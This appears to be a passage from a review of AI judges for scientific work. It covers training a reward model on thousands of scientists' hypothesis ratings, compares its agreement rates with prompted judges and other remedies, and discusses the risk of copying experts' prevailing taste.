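Training can use far more expert judgments than fit in a prompt. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, 5,259 scientists supplied 25,139 sets of ratings. Each scientist read up to five AI-written hypotheses based on their own paper and rated each one's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. The team used these ratings to train Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, as a reward model.

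The team turned each scientist's ratings into pairs and trained the model to give the preferred hypothesis a higher score. For each quality, the training procedure minimises

loss = −log σ(d − λm),

where d is the model's score for the preferred hypothesis minus its score for the other, m is the difference between the scientist's ratings, λ sets how much that difference matters, and σ converts a number into a probability.

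Suppose λ is 1 and the model scores the preferred hypothesis 2 points higher. If the scientist rated the two hypotheses 8 and 7, the loss is 0.31. If the ratings were 8 and 3, the loss rises to 3.05, because the model's lead is too small for such a clear preference.

In the team's comparison, general-purpose models prompted to choose between two hypotheses matched scientists' preferences on 53% to 61% of pairs, and the trained models matched them on 62% to 69%. But the two ranges cover different pairs. The first is for three prompted judges on 5,000 pairs from all fields, and the second is for a biology model and a social-science model, each tested only on its own field.

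| Judge | Pairs tested | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research, prompted | all fields together | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| General trained model | each field separately | 62–63% | 57–66% | 64–68% |
| Biology model | biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Social-science model | social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

The biology model scored 3 to 8 points above the best prompted judge. The general model's advantage was smaller. On biology, which supplied about two-thirds of the papers, it scored 63% on novelty, 64% on probability and 57% on feasibility, which was slightly below the prompted judge's overall feasibility score. Specialising didn't always help. The chemistry model, which had little training data, scored only 48% on feasibility.

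The team reports a larger average gain of 14 points over the strongest baselines, but that figure matches a comparison with Skywork-Reward, an existing reward model, not with the prompted judges in the table. The team also points out that the trained models beat the 61.0% agreement between independent reviewers. Those reviewers were assessing conference papers, not these hypotheses, so 61.0% is not a human ceiling for this test.

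The models learned, in part, which standard to apply. A model trained only on novelty matched scientists' feasibility preferences on 41% to 49% of pairs, so learning to judge novelty did not help it judge feasibility. In most fields it did clearly worse than guessing, probably because scientists often considered the more novel idea less feasible.

The trained model's prompt also included the scientist's own hypotheses, to represent that scientist's point of view. Scientists rated AI ideas that resembled their own as more feasible and more probable, so the model could improve its agreement with a scientist by favoring ideas similar to that scientist's own. A judge of SciArena answers would not normally have this information about the voter.

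### Comparing the gains

The table sets each remedy against the closest available control.

| Remedy | Control | Measure | Control's score | Score with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric, partly from surveys | direct verdict | agreement with experts | 71% | 74% |
| Web search | detailed prompt, no search | finding the answer without added errors | 78% | 80–81% |
| Matched expert examples, Qwen | random examples | rank correlation | 0.634 | 0.792 |
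| Training on ratings, biology model | best prompted judge, all fields | agreement with scientists | 59–61% | 62–69% |

These gains are measured on different scales, so we can't tell from their sizes which cause matters most. Moving one entry two places can raise a rank correlation by 0.14, while a three-point gain in agreement means that, on net, three more verdicts in every hundred are correct.

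The controls, random expert examples and ratings of a single quality, are more informative because they show a judge what experts prefer while adding little knowledge of the question at hand. Improvement from these controls supports the explanation that judges and experts reward different qualities. The evidence is strongest for literature reviews, where stronger judges given expert examples largely stopped undervaluing human drafts. However, those examples were matched, and the team reports the random control only for Qwen.

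Rubrics drawn partly from surveys usually beat those written from memory, which gives some support to the idea that judges lack knowledge. Rubrics written from memory also helped, which supports the idea that judges fail to use knowledge they have. The evidence that judges need access to sources is weaker, because search barely beat a better prompt at finding factual errors, and that test did not involve cited papers or expert votes. None of these remedies targets terminology.

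Prompts may also contribute to the low agreement. The detailed prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy on factual errors by 15 points, while asking SciArena's judges to reason step by step left most verdicts unchanged. One possible reason for the difference is that writing an answer first gives the judge something to compare against, which general advice to reason does not provide. Another is that a factual error is a definite mistake the judge can find, while a researcher's preference may depend on something the judge does not assess.

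Testing every remedy on the same SciArena pairs would allow a fair comparison. One judge could be given a rubric, the cited passages, past votes from other researchers, or combinations of these. Giving it unrelated text of the same length would show how much extra text alone changes its verdicts.

### Copying prevailing taste

A judge that learns from expert votes can also learn the experts' biases. In the hypothesis study, scientists rated an idea about 0.3 points more probable and about 0.3 points less novel, on a nine-point scale, when its textual similarity to their own was 0.1 higher. They were also more willing to pursue ideas they considered probable than ones they considered novel. The team warns that its reward models "encode current taste" and will need updating as fields change.

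Similarly, LitReview Arena warns that LitJudge could favour mainstream academic styles and fashionable topics over unusual but valuable reviews. Varying the research gaps in the prompt is meant to reduce this risk, but every gap still comes from an existing human draft.

Measuring agreement against more votes from the same experts cannot reveal this problem. If most of them undervalue an unfamiliar method, a judge that also undervalues it will score higher than one that recognises its merit.

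Later evidence could help separate good judgment from shared taste. Researchers could train a judge on votes cast before a certain date, then check whether the hypotheses it favoured held up in later experiments. For literature reviews, they could ask experts to vote again a few years later and see whether the judge had rejected drafts that the experts had come to prefer.
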